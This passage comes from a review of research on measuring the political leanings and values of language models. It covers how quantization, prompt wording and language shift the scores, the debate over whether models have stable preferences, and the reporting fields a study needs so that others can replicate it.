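Here $e$ is the share of answers that name a person when the correct answer is "can't tell", and $q$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. Suppose the original Llama names a person 19% of the time and 60% of these answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 100 × 0.19 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 3.8. If the 3-bit version names a person 65% of the time, still with 60% fitting the stereotype, its score is 13.0. The model has become worse at noticing that information is missing, but its preference for the stereotype is unchanged. If it still named a person only 19% of the time, $q$ would have to rise to 84% to give the same score, which would be a real change in preference. Because the score is the same in both cases, studies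 should report $e$ and $q$ separately.

The missing answers matter less in this half of BBQ. Even if 21.9% of the answers were missing here too, and all of them had been "can't tell", the 3-bit score would still be about 10.2. Missing answers are a bigger problem in a fairness test with only 140 prompts. Under SmoothQuant with 4-bit weights, the DeepSeek model built on Llama gave no usable answer to 91.4% of those prompts, so its fairness score at that setting is based on about 12 answers.

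Bias and incompetence can also be hard to separate in a single answer. In one sentence, an attendant reminds a driver to pick up the boss and refers to the driver as "her". The 3-bit version of the Qwen-based DeepSeek model inferred that "her" must be a woman and therefore the attendant, and it based the rest of its reasoning on that mistake. Hua and colleagues print a newly biased text from a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B. The text mentions HIV in a story about a transgender veteran and then becomes nonsense.

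The increase on BBQ was also uneven. Llama's score rose significantly at six of the seven settings, but the score of the DeepSeek model built on Llama rose significantly at only one. AWQ left Qwen's score at 2.2 at 3 and 8 bits but lowered it to 1.6 at 4 bits.

Marcuzzi and colleagues ran each version only once, with greedy decoding, so numerical noise may explain some of the smaller changes. The original Llama scored 3.8, and all three 8-bit versions scored between 5.3 and 5.9. A second run of the original would show how much of that increase is due to precision. The large increase at 3 bits is less likely to be noise.

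### Why the Political Compass score barely moves

Precision had the smallest effect of the settings Debevc and colleagues varied, even with nf4 as the 4-bit method. Their two measures based on the most probable answers, directional agreement and extremeness, also changed by at most 0.05 between precisions. Many answers could still have flipped, because their method removes most of the effect of flips on a score.

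One reason is that they score probabilities, which hardly change when two nearly tied answers swap places. Flips on different statements also cancel out. If 13% of the 62 answers each move one step in a random direction, the score from a single questionnaire answered with greedy decoding shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the economic axis and 0.4 on the social axis. Averaging over 300 prompts reduces these to about 0.03 and 0.02 points if quantization flips different statements under different prompts.

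When someone runs one questionnaire with one prompt and greedy decoding, the shifts from quantization can cancel out only across the questionnaire's statements. The score could reasonably shift by half a point or more when they switch to a 4-bit version, even if the average over many prompts hardly changes.

Debevc and colleagues ran their written-answer experiment only at the original precision, so it does not show whether quantization shifts political positions in written answers, the format in which bias rose in the BBQ results. When they scored the answer keys directly, they found that the effect of telling a model to accept each statement's premise varied with precision, which suggests that precision and wording interact.

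Kamal and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They ran Llama 3.2 1B with and without quantization to check whether their 4-bit findings would hold at full precision, and concluded that the results were mostly consistent. But they compared which settings had significant effects in each version and did not check whether the two versions had the same political score.

The retraining results suggest that precision did matter for this model. The table shows the difference on the social axis between the original model and each retrained one. Opposite signs mean training moved the score in opposite directions.

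| Training data | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | -4.11 | +3.78 |
| Political news articles | -5.59 | -0.65 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | -4.31 | +1.53 |
| Summaries of political news | -4.72 | +3.01 |
| General conversations | -3.32 | +0.04 |
| Political conversations | -5.06 | -1.76 |

The two columns differ by 3.3 to 7.9 compass points. They would match if the two versions had started from the same score and responded to training in the same way, so quantization must have changed the starting score, the effect of training, or both.

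The shift in the Llama model's social score isn't necessarily a change in political leaning. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model gave answers that didn't depend on the content of the PCT statements, and this Llama model is the same size. If a model mostly repeats one answer, a small change in its logits could make it repeat a different one and move the social score by several points. Larger models that respond to the statements probably don't shift this much, but the only direct evidence comes from the Gemma and Qwen models that Debevc and colleagues tested.

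### Value surveys and GGUF files

The two large quantization studies used bias benchmarks, not value surveys. Kirsten and colleagues included survey questions in their compression study, but their inequality score could stay the same while many answers changed. A flip rate from BBQ doesn't apply directly to a value survey, because it depends on how evenly the model's probability is split between the answers to each question. Flips are also less likely to cancel out in a short survey. If 13% of answers changed on the cultural map's ten questions, that would be one or two answers, and a single answer can noticeably move the model's position.

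Another gap in the evidence is GGUF, the format that Llama.cpp and Ollama use to run models on home computers. GGUF has its own rounding methods, and many of the popular "4-bit" files keep some parts of the model at higher precision, so they average more than 4 bits per weight. They may therefore cause fewer flips than plain 4-bit rounding. The studies by Hua, Marcuzzi, Debevc and Kamal and their colleagues used other methods, so they can't confirm this. Nguyen and Ahmad used Ollama but didn't compare precisions. A direct test would give the same prompts to a GGUF file and to the 16-bit model it came from, then count how many answers changed in each direction.

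## Does the instability mean that models have no values to measure?

A model's political score can change when a researcher rewords the instruction, switches to another language or loads a 4-bit version of the model. Some researchers conclude that the scores come mostly from the test. Others believe that models have a stable political leaning despite this variation, that each model has a range of positions that researchers should report in full, or that only behavior in realistic use counts. Much of the disagreement is about which claims the scores can support.

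### The scores come mostly from the test

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values. Stability means that trivial changes in format don't change a model's answers. Extrapolation means that its answers on a few cultural topics predict its answers on others. Steering means that a prompt can make it answer like people from a particular country. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature 0.

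One test of stability used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, listed the options in ascending or descending order, and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so two researchers who listed the options in opposite orders could match the same model with different countries.

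A less direct test gave similar results. The models rated 600 pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed the results on three dimensions, but not the same three. The effect sizes reported for asking for reasons are hard to interpret, because the formula multiplies each group's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. If the groups differ in size, the formula gives a non-zero effect even when their averages are identical.

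We can learn little about models in particular from the extrapolation result, because a handful of cultural questions is a poor guide to the rest for people too. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into groups using six cultural dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance, both for real survey data and for models role-playing the countries.

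In the steering test, the models answered as if they came from each of the 15 countries. With a published cultural prompt, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94. But a single real person would also differ from their national average. Country averages with a standard deviation of 0.114 are typically about 0.16 apart on a question. If individuals differ from their own country's average by 0.3, that is nearly twice the distance between countries. Such individual variation could explain the 1.94, but not the 6.14.

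Khan and colleagues accept that the three assumptions may hold in particular cases, and they don't conclude that cultural surveys of models are worthless. But their position puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats a score as a property of the model.

### A stable lean lies under the noise

A larger test can give a steadier result even if individual answers change. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. They gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-conservative and far-right ones.

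The researchers then changed the voting prompt for the Dutch and Norwegian motions. They added detail, reversed the order of "for" and "against", or replaced these words with pairs such as "support" and "oppose". Small models such as Mistral 7B changed a noticeable share of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini changed few. Every model's pattern of agreement with the parties stayed nearly the same.

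The number of motions helps explain this. Suppose a new wording flips 10% of a model's votes, and each flip is equally likely to raise or lower its agreement with a party. The agreement rate would typically move by 0.6 percentage points over 2,701 motions, compared with about 4 points on a 62-item test.

A habit that affects every wording doesn't cancel this way. A model that votes for everything agrees with each party as often as that party votes "for". If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones, the model looks left-wing. None of the rewordings would reveal this, because they all keep one positive and one negative answer. In the Spanish results, the models' positions fall almost on a straight line across the ideological map, which could happen if the models differed mainly in how often they voted "for".

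Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain by a habit of agreeing. The researchers compared the models' votes on the same motions with and without the name of the party said to have proposed them. A general tendency to say "for" would affect both sets of votes equally. Most models were less supportive when the named party was right-conservative or far-right. This shows a reaction to the party's name, which may differ from the models' reaction to the party's policies.

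### Do models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a stronger claim, that large models have value systems of their own. They gave 23 models pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which the model preferred. They usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and presented every pair in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

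$$p_{12} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

Here $p_{12}$ is the probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2, $z$ is the gap between their average utilities relative to the spread, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts $z$ into a probability. If a single ranking underlies the choices, the formula should also predict choices that weren't used to fit it. These predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

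The robustness checks covered GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the framing and option labels, and put the questions after long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, with correlations above 0.99 across temperatures.

Mazeika and colleagues also argue that when a model answers "A" whichever order the options come in, it is expressing indifference in a forced choice, not just favouring a position. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when it had to choose between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns these "A" answers into a 50–50 preference, and across many models it also made the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

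High correlations don't protect every conclusion that the paper draws. Its best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, the researchers fit a curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ for $N$ lives in each country. If two countries share the same $a$, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and the gap between the two $b$ values is 0.46, which gives a rate of 10 to 1. If a new wording changes the gap by 0.23, the rate falls to about 3 to 1 or rises to about 32 to 1. But if the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, random changes of that size would leave a correlation of about 0.97 between the old and new utilities. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the preference much better than the rate.

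Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of lives for 11 countries with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. They take this as a sign that the forced choice produced the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright, so they could reply that the neutral option hides the preferences. Both explanations fit the data, and under either one, GPT-4o favours some countries when it has no neutral option.

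Other critics tested the preferences themselves. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries shift with its deployment context. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1%. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58.6% and 74.3%. Coherence therefore depended more on reasoning than on size, which conflicts with the trend Mazeika and colleagues reported.

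The test is strict because a small dip at any of the seven steps counts as a failure. If each of the six increases had an independent 8.5% chance of producing a dip, 58.6% of cases would pass, the same rate as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. So the model could respond correctly to most single improvements and still often fail the test.

### Each model has a range of positions

On a third view, the variation between configurations is part of the result. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that a political test measures an outcome that depends on the language and the questionnaire, and that the model need not have a political attribute that is independent of language. A study would then report the average, the spread and how often the model falls on each side of the centre. The noise-to-signal ratio fits this approach because it compares the spread within a model with the differences between models.

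Their economic coordinates on the Political Compass, each averaged over four runs at temperature 0.5, show what a single figure leaves out:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -5.65 | -3.53 | -0.87 |
| GPT-4o | -5.68 | -5.75 | -6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | -5.71 | -5.81 | -7.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | -6.28 | -6.28 | -5.96 |
| Mistral Large | -4.87 | -6.59 | -6.18 |

Every coordinate is left of center, but Mistral Large is the least left-wing of the five models in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. The claim that Mistral is more centrist than GPT-4o is therefore true only for some configurations.

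A distribution also depends on how much weight each configuration gets. If the three languages count equally, the average for GPT-3.5 is -3.35. If English gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, the average is -4.96. Which weighting is better depends on the study's purpose. Weights based on actual use would suit a study of what users see, while equal weights would suit a study of how much language matters.

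Averaging over more configurations makes the result more precise but doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose each score is the sum of a lean of -2, a bias of -1.5 that all the prompts share, and an independent random part with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 100 prompts will be close to -3.5, with a standard error of 0.1. A researcher could easily mistake that small standard error for proof that the lean is -3.5.

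Such shared biases are plausible. Earlier work on sycophancy suggests that models infer from any questionnaire that a progressive researcher is asking. If so, rewording the questions won't change that inference. To detect it, researchers have to vary the suspected cause, for example by telling the model that the user is conservative.

### Only behavior in realistic use counts

Röttger and colleagues wanted tests to resemble what users ask. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) did this for social media in *Whose Side Are You On?*, using 4,600 posts by politicians from governing and opposition groups in 23 countries. For each post, nine models answered five multiple-choice questions, wrote a reply, and wrote a comment for quoting the post. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, classified the replies and comments as supporting, opposing, neutral or unsure. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian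 political groups and oppose posts from Russia's ruling party.

The posts are real, but the researchers told the models to identify the post's position and then state their own, which few users would do. They also excluded posts on which a model's answers conflicted too much across the formats. This makes the remaining positions more trustworthy, but it also guarantees that they look stable, so readers also need to know how many posts were excluded. Human checkers agreed with the classification on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments, so it adds some error too.

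Barmettler gives the most direct evidence that one political test may not predict another. Eight leading models' agreement with the left-wing Social Democrats was on average 37 percentage points lower on the referendums than on the questionnaire, compared with a 6-point fall for the centre-right FDP. Some of the fall comes from the answer format, because the questionnaire uses a four-point scale and the referendums allow only yes or no. Barmettler suggests that models may support progressive principles but reject more proposals when the trade-offs are concrete.

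A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict its direction in the referendums (correlation -0.25). With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.8 to +0.55. The models also differed little on the questionnaire, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The result is better evidence that the group as a whole shifted than that the two tests are unrelated.

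Using real decisions doesn't always remove the left-wing lean. Chen and colleagues found one when models voted on real motions. Their models were older and mostly much smaller than Barmettler's, and the countries and proposals also differed, so we can't tell which difference matters. Neither test quite matches realistic use, because people seldom ask a chatbot to cast a one-word vote.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether a model's preferences affect its work. They first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, replicating the finding that models' preferences form coherent rankings.

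Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. That outcome was either high or low in the model's own ranking. Three judge models compared the texts without seeing the promise, and they preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Texts written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work.

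This counts against the idea that the rankings act as motives, but less clearly against the idea that models have values at all. A conscientious writer may work equally hard whichever charity benefits. The models also wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome could affect their work in some cases. Preferences seem to predict some kinds of behavior better than others. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

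### Would people pass the same tests?

People also answer differently when survey designers change the length of the scale, ask for reasons or show two options together instead of separately. Khan and colleagues chose several of the changes they tested because they are known to affect human answers. Few researchers conclude from such effects that people have no values, so sensitivity to format alone can't show that models have none.

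It is harder to say whether models are more sensitive than people. The 0.114 in the stability test measures differences between countries, not how far people's answers move when the options are reversed. A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered questionnaires and calculate the same statistic for both. Moore and colleagues came closer and found large models at least as consistent as people, though on a measure that favours models.

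Two differences limit the analogy. In a poll of 1,000 people, many individual quirks cancel out, but running one model 1,000 times is more like polling the same person 1,000 times. The link between survey answers and behavior is also better established for people than for models, for which the evidence is newer and mixed.

### Which conclusions survive?

The four views disagree most about exact scores and least about broad directions:

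| View | Direction of lean | Exact coordinate | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the test | Only if it survives changes of format and questionnaire | No | No |
| Stable lean | Yes | Approximately | Yes, if the models are far apart |
| Range of positions | Yes, as the share of configurations on each side | Only as an average with its spread and weights | As the chance that one model scores above another |
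| Realistic use | Only for the kind of request tested | No | Only for the kind of request tested |

For the newest models, the best evidence on direction comes from Vasilyev's study of presidential actions, which ended on 12 October 2026. All five chatbot configurations, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6, ranked the four administrations in the same order. On a scale from -5 to +5, the average scores were +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, -0.67 for Trump's first term and -2.95 for his second. These scores are judgments of consequences, so they don't directly show which policies a model would support. Claude Opus 5 also helped choose the 40 actions, and a different selection could give different averages.

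The size of the scores was less stable than their direction. After Mistral changed its chat service in the middle of the month, the average strength of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50. On five days in September, both settings of Claude Opus 5 gave many more neutral scores, reaching 14% at the higher setting, with no visible change in the interface. Testing only on those days would have made the model look more moderate.

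Vasilyev warns that "robustness is not correctness", because models trained on similar data may share the same errors. The study's single prompt could also have biased all the models in the same way.

There is even less evidence on models released later in 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 during the experiment, but Vasilyev kept testing the earlier versions. The newest OpenAI models in the studies of preferences and referendums belong to the GPT-5.4 family. A broad direction that has held across several generations and questionnaires is a reasonable first guess for a new model, but a coordinate or rank is not, because both can change with the language even when the model stays the same.

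## What must a study do and report so that others can repeat it?

When two labs publish different political scores for the same model, the provider may have changed the model, the labs may have used different chat templates, or the difference may be noise. Readers can tell which explanation is right only if both studies describe what they ran, and many studies leave out basic details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and obtained the full text of 4,766. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among those on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on.

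### Three ways of repeating a study

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, define their three terms by what the second study keeps the same:

| Term | Stays the same | Changes | Example with the PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicability | Data, code and model | Nothing | The same prompts go to the same model again |
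| Reproducibility | Model | Data | The same model answers a different questionnaire |
| Robustness | Data | Model, version or prompt | The PCT statements come with a new instruction |

Some bodies, including the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, swap the meanings of the first two words, so a study that claims a result "reproduces" needs to define the word.

The definitions need some adapting for value tests because Timoneda and Vallejo Vera write mainly for researchers who use models to label texts. Disagreement between models is a nuisance in that work, but it is often the finding in a value study. A robustness check on a claim about GPT-4o should keep GPT-4o and change the wording, the answer format or the language. Testing other models checks a broader claim, such as that chatbots in general lean left.

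A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Barmettler's study, models leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire but not in referendums. Repeating the questionnaire exactly might give the same left-wing score every time, but the lean would still not appear in the referendums.

### How close is close enough?

Because a model's answers vary between runs, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue against requiring a replication to match the original result exactly. They treat each run as one draw from a distribution, so the original researchers should run the test repeatedly and report the average and the spread. A replication succeeds if its results fall within margins that the original researchers set beforehand, such as two standard deviations around the reported average, with similar limits for the spread and for the number of items whose answers change. When Gemma 4 classified political advertisements,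 three runs scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. A replication that scored 0.50 would fail because it is more than two standard deviations from the average.

For a value test, it matters which standard deviation the margin uses. Suppose a study gives a model the PCT with 30 wordings and reports an average economic score of -3.0. The scores from single questionnaires have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Twice that is 2.2, so a second laboratory's average of -0.9 would pass, although averages over 30 wordings typically vary by only about 0.2. The margin should come from the standard error of the difference between the two averages:

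$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

With standard errors of 0.2, this is about 0.3, which gives a margin of about 0.6 points.

That margin is appropriate for a robustness check with 30 new wordings. If the second laboratory reuses the original wordings, their effects cancel out of the difference between the studies, leaving only the random variation between seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.5 between seeds, the standard error of the difference falls to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/30} \approx 0.13$ and the margin to about 0.26. A gap of 0.4 points, which is within the margin for new wordings, would then be a failed replication and a good reason to compare the two laboratories' templates and model files.

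If margins are based only on noise, imprecise studies are easier to replicate. When the original researchers used a single prompt, their margin is so wide that almost any result replicates theirs. Researchers should therefore also state how large a difference would change their conclusion. A model that shifts from -3 to -2 is still left of centre, but a shift of half a point could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

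### More prompts or more seeds?

With $P$ prompts and $S$ seeds for each prompt, the standard error of the average score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{P \times S}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation between prompts once seed noise is removed, and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between seeds for one prompt. If these are 1.0 and 0.5 compass points, different designs give these results:

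| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Questionnaires | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.11 |

Thirty prompts with one seed each give an estimate five times as precise as one prompt with 100 seeds, with less than a third of the runs. For a fixed number of questionnaires, the second term under the root is the same however the researcher divides them between prompts and seeds, so only the number of prompts affects precision.

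Extra seeds become worthwhile when a new prompt costs much more than another run, for example because a translator has to check it. If a prompt costs $c_{\text{prompt}}$ and a run costs $c_{\text{run}}$, the best number of seeds per prompt is

$$S = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

If adding a prompt uses as much of the budget as 100 runs, five seeds per prompt is best, but the benefit over one seed is small. With a total budget equal to 3,000 runs, the standard error is 0.19 for 28 prompts with five seeds each and 0.21 for 29 prompts with one seed each.

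With one seed per prompt, a study can calculate the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 30 scores divided by $\sqrt{30}$. It needs more than one seed per prompt to separate variation due to wording from variation due to chance, and running a second seed on ten of the prompts would give a rough estimate of each.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from all the wordings the claim covers. Thirty paraphrases by the same chatbot may share its habits. If those shared habits account for a fifth of the prompt variance, the standard error is 0.48 instead of 0.20, and adding more paraphrases from that chatbot can't bring it below 0.45. Results from English prompts also can't be generalized to French ones. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they aren't if the chatbot being tested remembers earlier conversations. Finally, it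 treats the questionnaire as fixed, so the result applies to those 62 statements, not to political statements in general.

Two models are easier to compare if both answer the same prompts, because a wording that pushes both models' scores to the left cancels out of the difference. If the prompts' effects on the two models have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the models' scores has a standard error of 0.22 with 30 shared prompts and 0.29 with a separate set for each model.

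Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, plan studies with a third number, $M$, the number of models. They use models to label business texts, so averaging over several models makes the labels more reliable. In a value study, that average describes a group of models and can hide differences between them.

### What existing standards cover

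*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, June 2026) presents *GUIDE-LLM*, the most relevant checklist for value studies. It covers studies that use models as tools and studies of the models themselves. The researchers began with 29 possible items. Sixty-eight experts rated these, and a panel of 80 then voted on a revised list. The final checklist has 14 items, each of which received more than two thirds of the votes.

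A study should report its temperature, other sampling limits, seeds, number of runs, quantization and reasoning settings. It should also report the exact prompts, the system instructions, and how the researchers handled unusable output.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist meant to stop readers from taking a test of one old or weak model as evidence about "AI". Its items include the exact model version, the test date, the reasoning mode and effort, the use of tools, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that leave out the version, the reasoning mode or the level of capability that the paper makes claims about. The checklist's separate specification instead calls for rejection when the version or the test date is missing, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The test date is essential for a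 commercial model that can change without notice.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera have their own disclosure list. The next table compares the three lists on five settings that can change a score or make it misleading, as earlier sections showed.

| Setting | *GUIDE-LLM* | VERSIO-AI item titles | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Not named, but system instructions are | Not named | Not named, but the system message is |
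| Precision | Named | Not named | Named, as a change to the model |
| Inference engine | Not named, only the type of access | Not named, only the provider and type of access | Covered by software libraries and versions |
| Option order | Visible in the exact prompt if it never changes | Not named | Named as an example of a change made during testing |
| Refusals | Not named, but empty and unusable responses are | Not named | Not named |

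Researchers could therefore complete any of the three checklists without stating which chat template they used. Shared code would often show the template, and *GUIDE-LLM* has an item on code sharing, but researchers can answer "no" to it.

Official guidance is more general. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices mainly for technical staff who evaluate models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't list individual settings.

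A second NIST report, AI 800-3, analyzes benchmark results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation at once, including how hard each question is. NIST demonstrated this statistical method on 22 language models and three benchmarks whose questions have correct answers. Political statements have no correct answers, but researchers could use the same method to separate the effects of statements, wordings and languages.

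An international network of government AI institutes published its own guide in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, which are the hardest parts of a value study. It also excludes refusal testing, but only in the sense of checking whether a model turns down harmful requests, so the exclusion is no reason to ignore refusals on a questionnaire.

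Two AI companies have published tests that avoid multiple choice. OpenAI described one in October 2025, with about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each phrased with five different political slants. A model grades the replies for five kinds of bias, including political refusals. Anthropic published a test in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts, where each pair approaches one topic from opposite political sides. A grading model checks whether both replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions, so others can run the test.

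Both companies treat refusals as a result, which is an advantage over the three checklists. Option order isn't an issue because the replies are written. But outsiders who repeat the tests on a commercial model can't see its full template, precision or engine. They also depend on a grading model that may change.

### A list of fields for value tests

The following list combines these standards and fills the gaps. The example entries describe an invented study of Llama 3.1 8B on the PCT.

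| Field | Reason | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One name can cover several versions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the repository revision and a checksum for each file |
| Date and access | Providers change hosted models | Local run, 1 to 3 December 2026 |
| Precision | Rounding flips near-tied answers | BF16 weights and activations, no quantization |
| Engine and hardware | They affect rounding, and some engines supply the template | vLLM 0.11.2, one RTX A6000, one request at a time |
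| Template and system prompt | Software can add text unseen | Developer's template, no system prompt, date line fixed at 26 July 2024, full strings in the archive |
| Questionnaire and language | Scores differ between tests and translations | PCT, all 62 statements, English |
| Prompts and their origin | Wording moves the score | 30 instructions drawn at random from 200 that three people wrote |
| Answer format and option order | Models favour some positions and labels | Forced choice, keys A to D, four arrangements used seven or eight times each |
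| Decoding | It changes the spread and can move the average | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no top-k limit |
| Reasoning | It can change the answer | The model has no reasoning mode |
| Runs and seeds | Readers need them to judge the noise | One seed per prompt, plus a second seed for ten prompts |
| Reading the answers | Parsers and grading models make mistakes | First letter from A to D; two people checked 200 replies |
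| Missing answers | Gaps can create or hide a lean | First seeds: 41 of 1,860 answers missing, of which 25 refusals, 12 two-sided replies and 4 broken texts |
| Scoring | The PCT's own formula is private | Reconstructed formula, with code |
| Result | A single coordinate hides the uncertainty | Economic -2.8, standard error 0.2, standard deviation between questionnaires 1.1 |
| Plan and changes | Readers need to know what the researchers decided after seeing results | Plan registered on 24 November 2026; one change, to the parser |

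The safest way to record the template is to report the complete text the model received, including the markers. A description such as "default template" may refer to a different template after an update.

A study should also report where its prompts came from, because models may recognise an artificial prompt as a test. Chalkidis asked human and model judges which prompts a person was most likely to have typed. Human judges ranked templated prompts first less often than the best-ranked group, by 14.5 percentage points, and for model judges the gap was 29.5 points. He did not test whether models answer differently when they recognise such a prompt, but others can check this if they know where the prompts came from.

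### Refusals and other missing answers

A model that refuses every time gives consistent output, which carelessly written code can record as perfect stability. Nguyen and Ahmad avoid this by marking seed noise as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers to a question.

The missing answers aren't random. Llama 3.1 8B refused Nguyen and Ahmad's questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 system prompts, and these are among the questions on which countries differ most. AceGPT-7B always refused the question on national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the midpoint of the scale to show what happens when researchers replace missing answers. With that value, the model, which was built for Arabic speakers, was closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, though they don't treat this as a real position.

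On the PCT, researchers can calculate how much missing answers could change a score. If a model refuses five of the 18 economic statements, worth 1.11 points each on average, its economic score could lie anywhere in a range of about 5.6 points. The uncertainty is probably smaller, because reaching either end would require the most left-wing or most right-wing answer to all five. But a standard error of 0.2 calculated from the other 13 statements would be badly misleading.

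A study should report how many answers are missing for each statement, the score under a rule, chosen in advance, for handling missing answers, and the range of scores those answers could have produced. It should also count each reason for a missing answer separately, since few of the invalid Political Compass Test responses that Röttger and colleagues read were outright refusals. For example, a reply that stops because the model ran out of tokens while reasoning is a technical fault that researchers can fix by raising the token limit.

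Rewording a question until the model answers can produce noisy answers. Nguyen and Ahmad's reworded question about God had a noise-to-signal ratio of 7.31 for one model, higher than any ratio in their final results. Researchers who reword a question should use the new version for every model and report the results for both versions.

### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

Suppose a model's true economic score is 0, with the same standard deviations as before. A researcher who tries ten prompts once each and publishes only the most left-wing result will report about -1.7 on average. If the paper includes the exact prompt and seed, another laboratory with the same set-up can reproduce the -1.7 exactly. Disclosing the full final configuration therefore doesn't protect against selection, which only a test with other prompts would expose.

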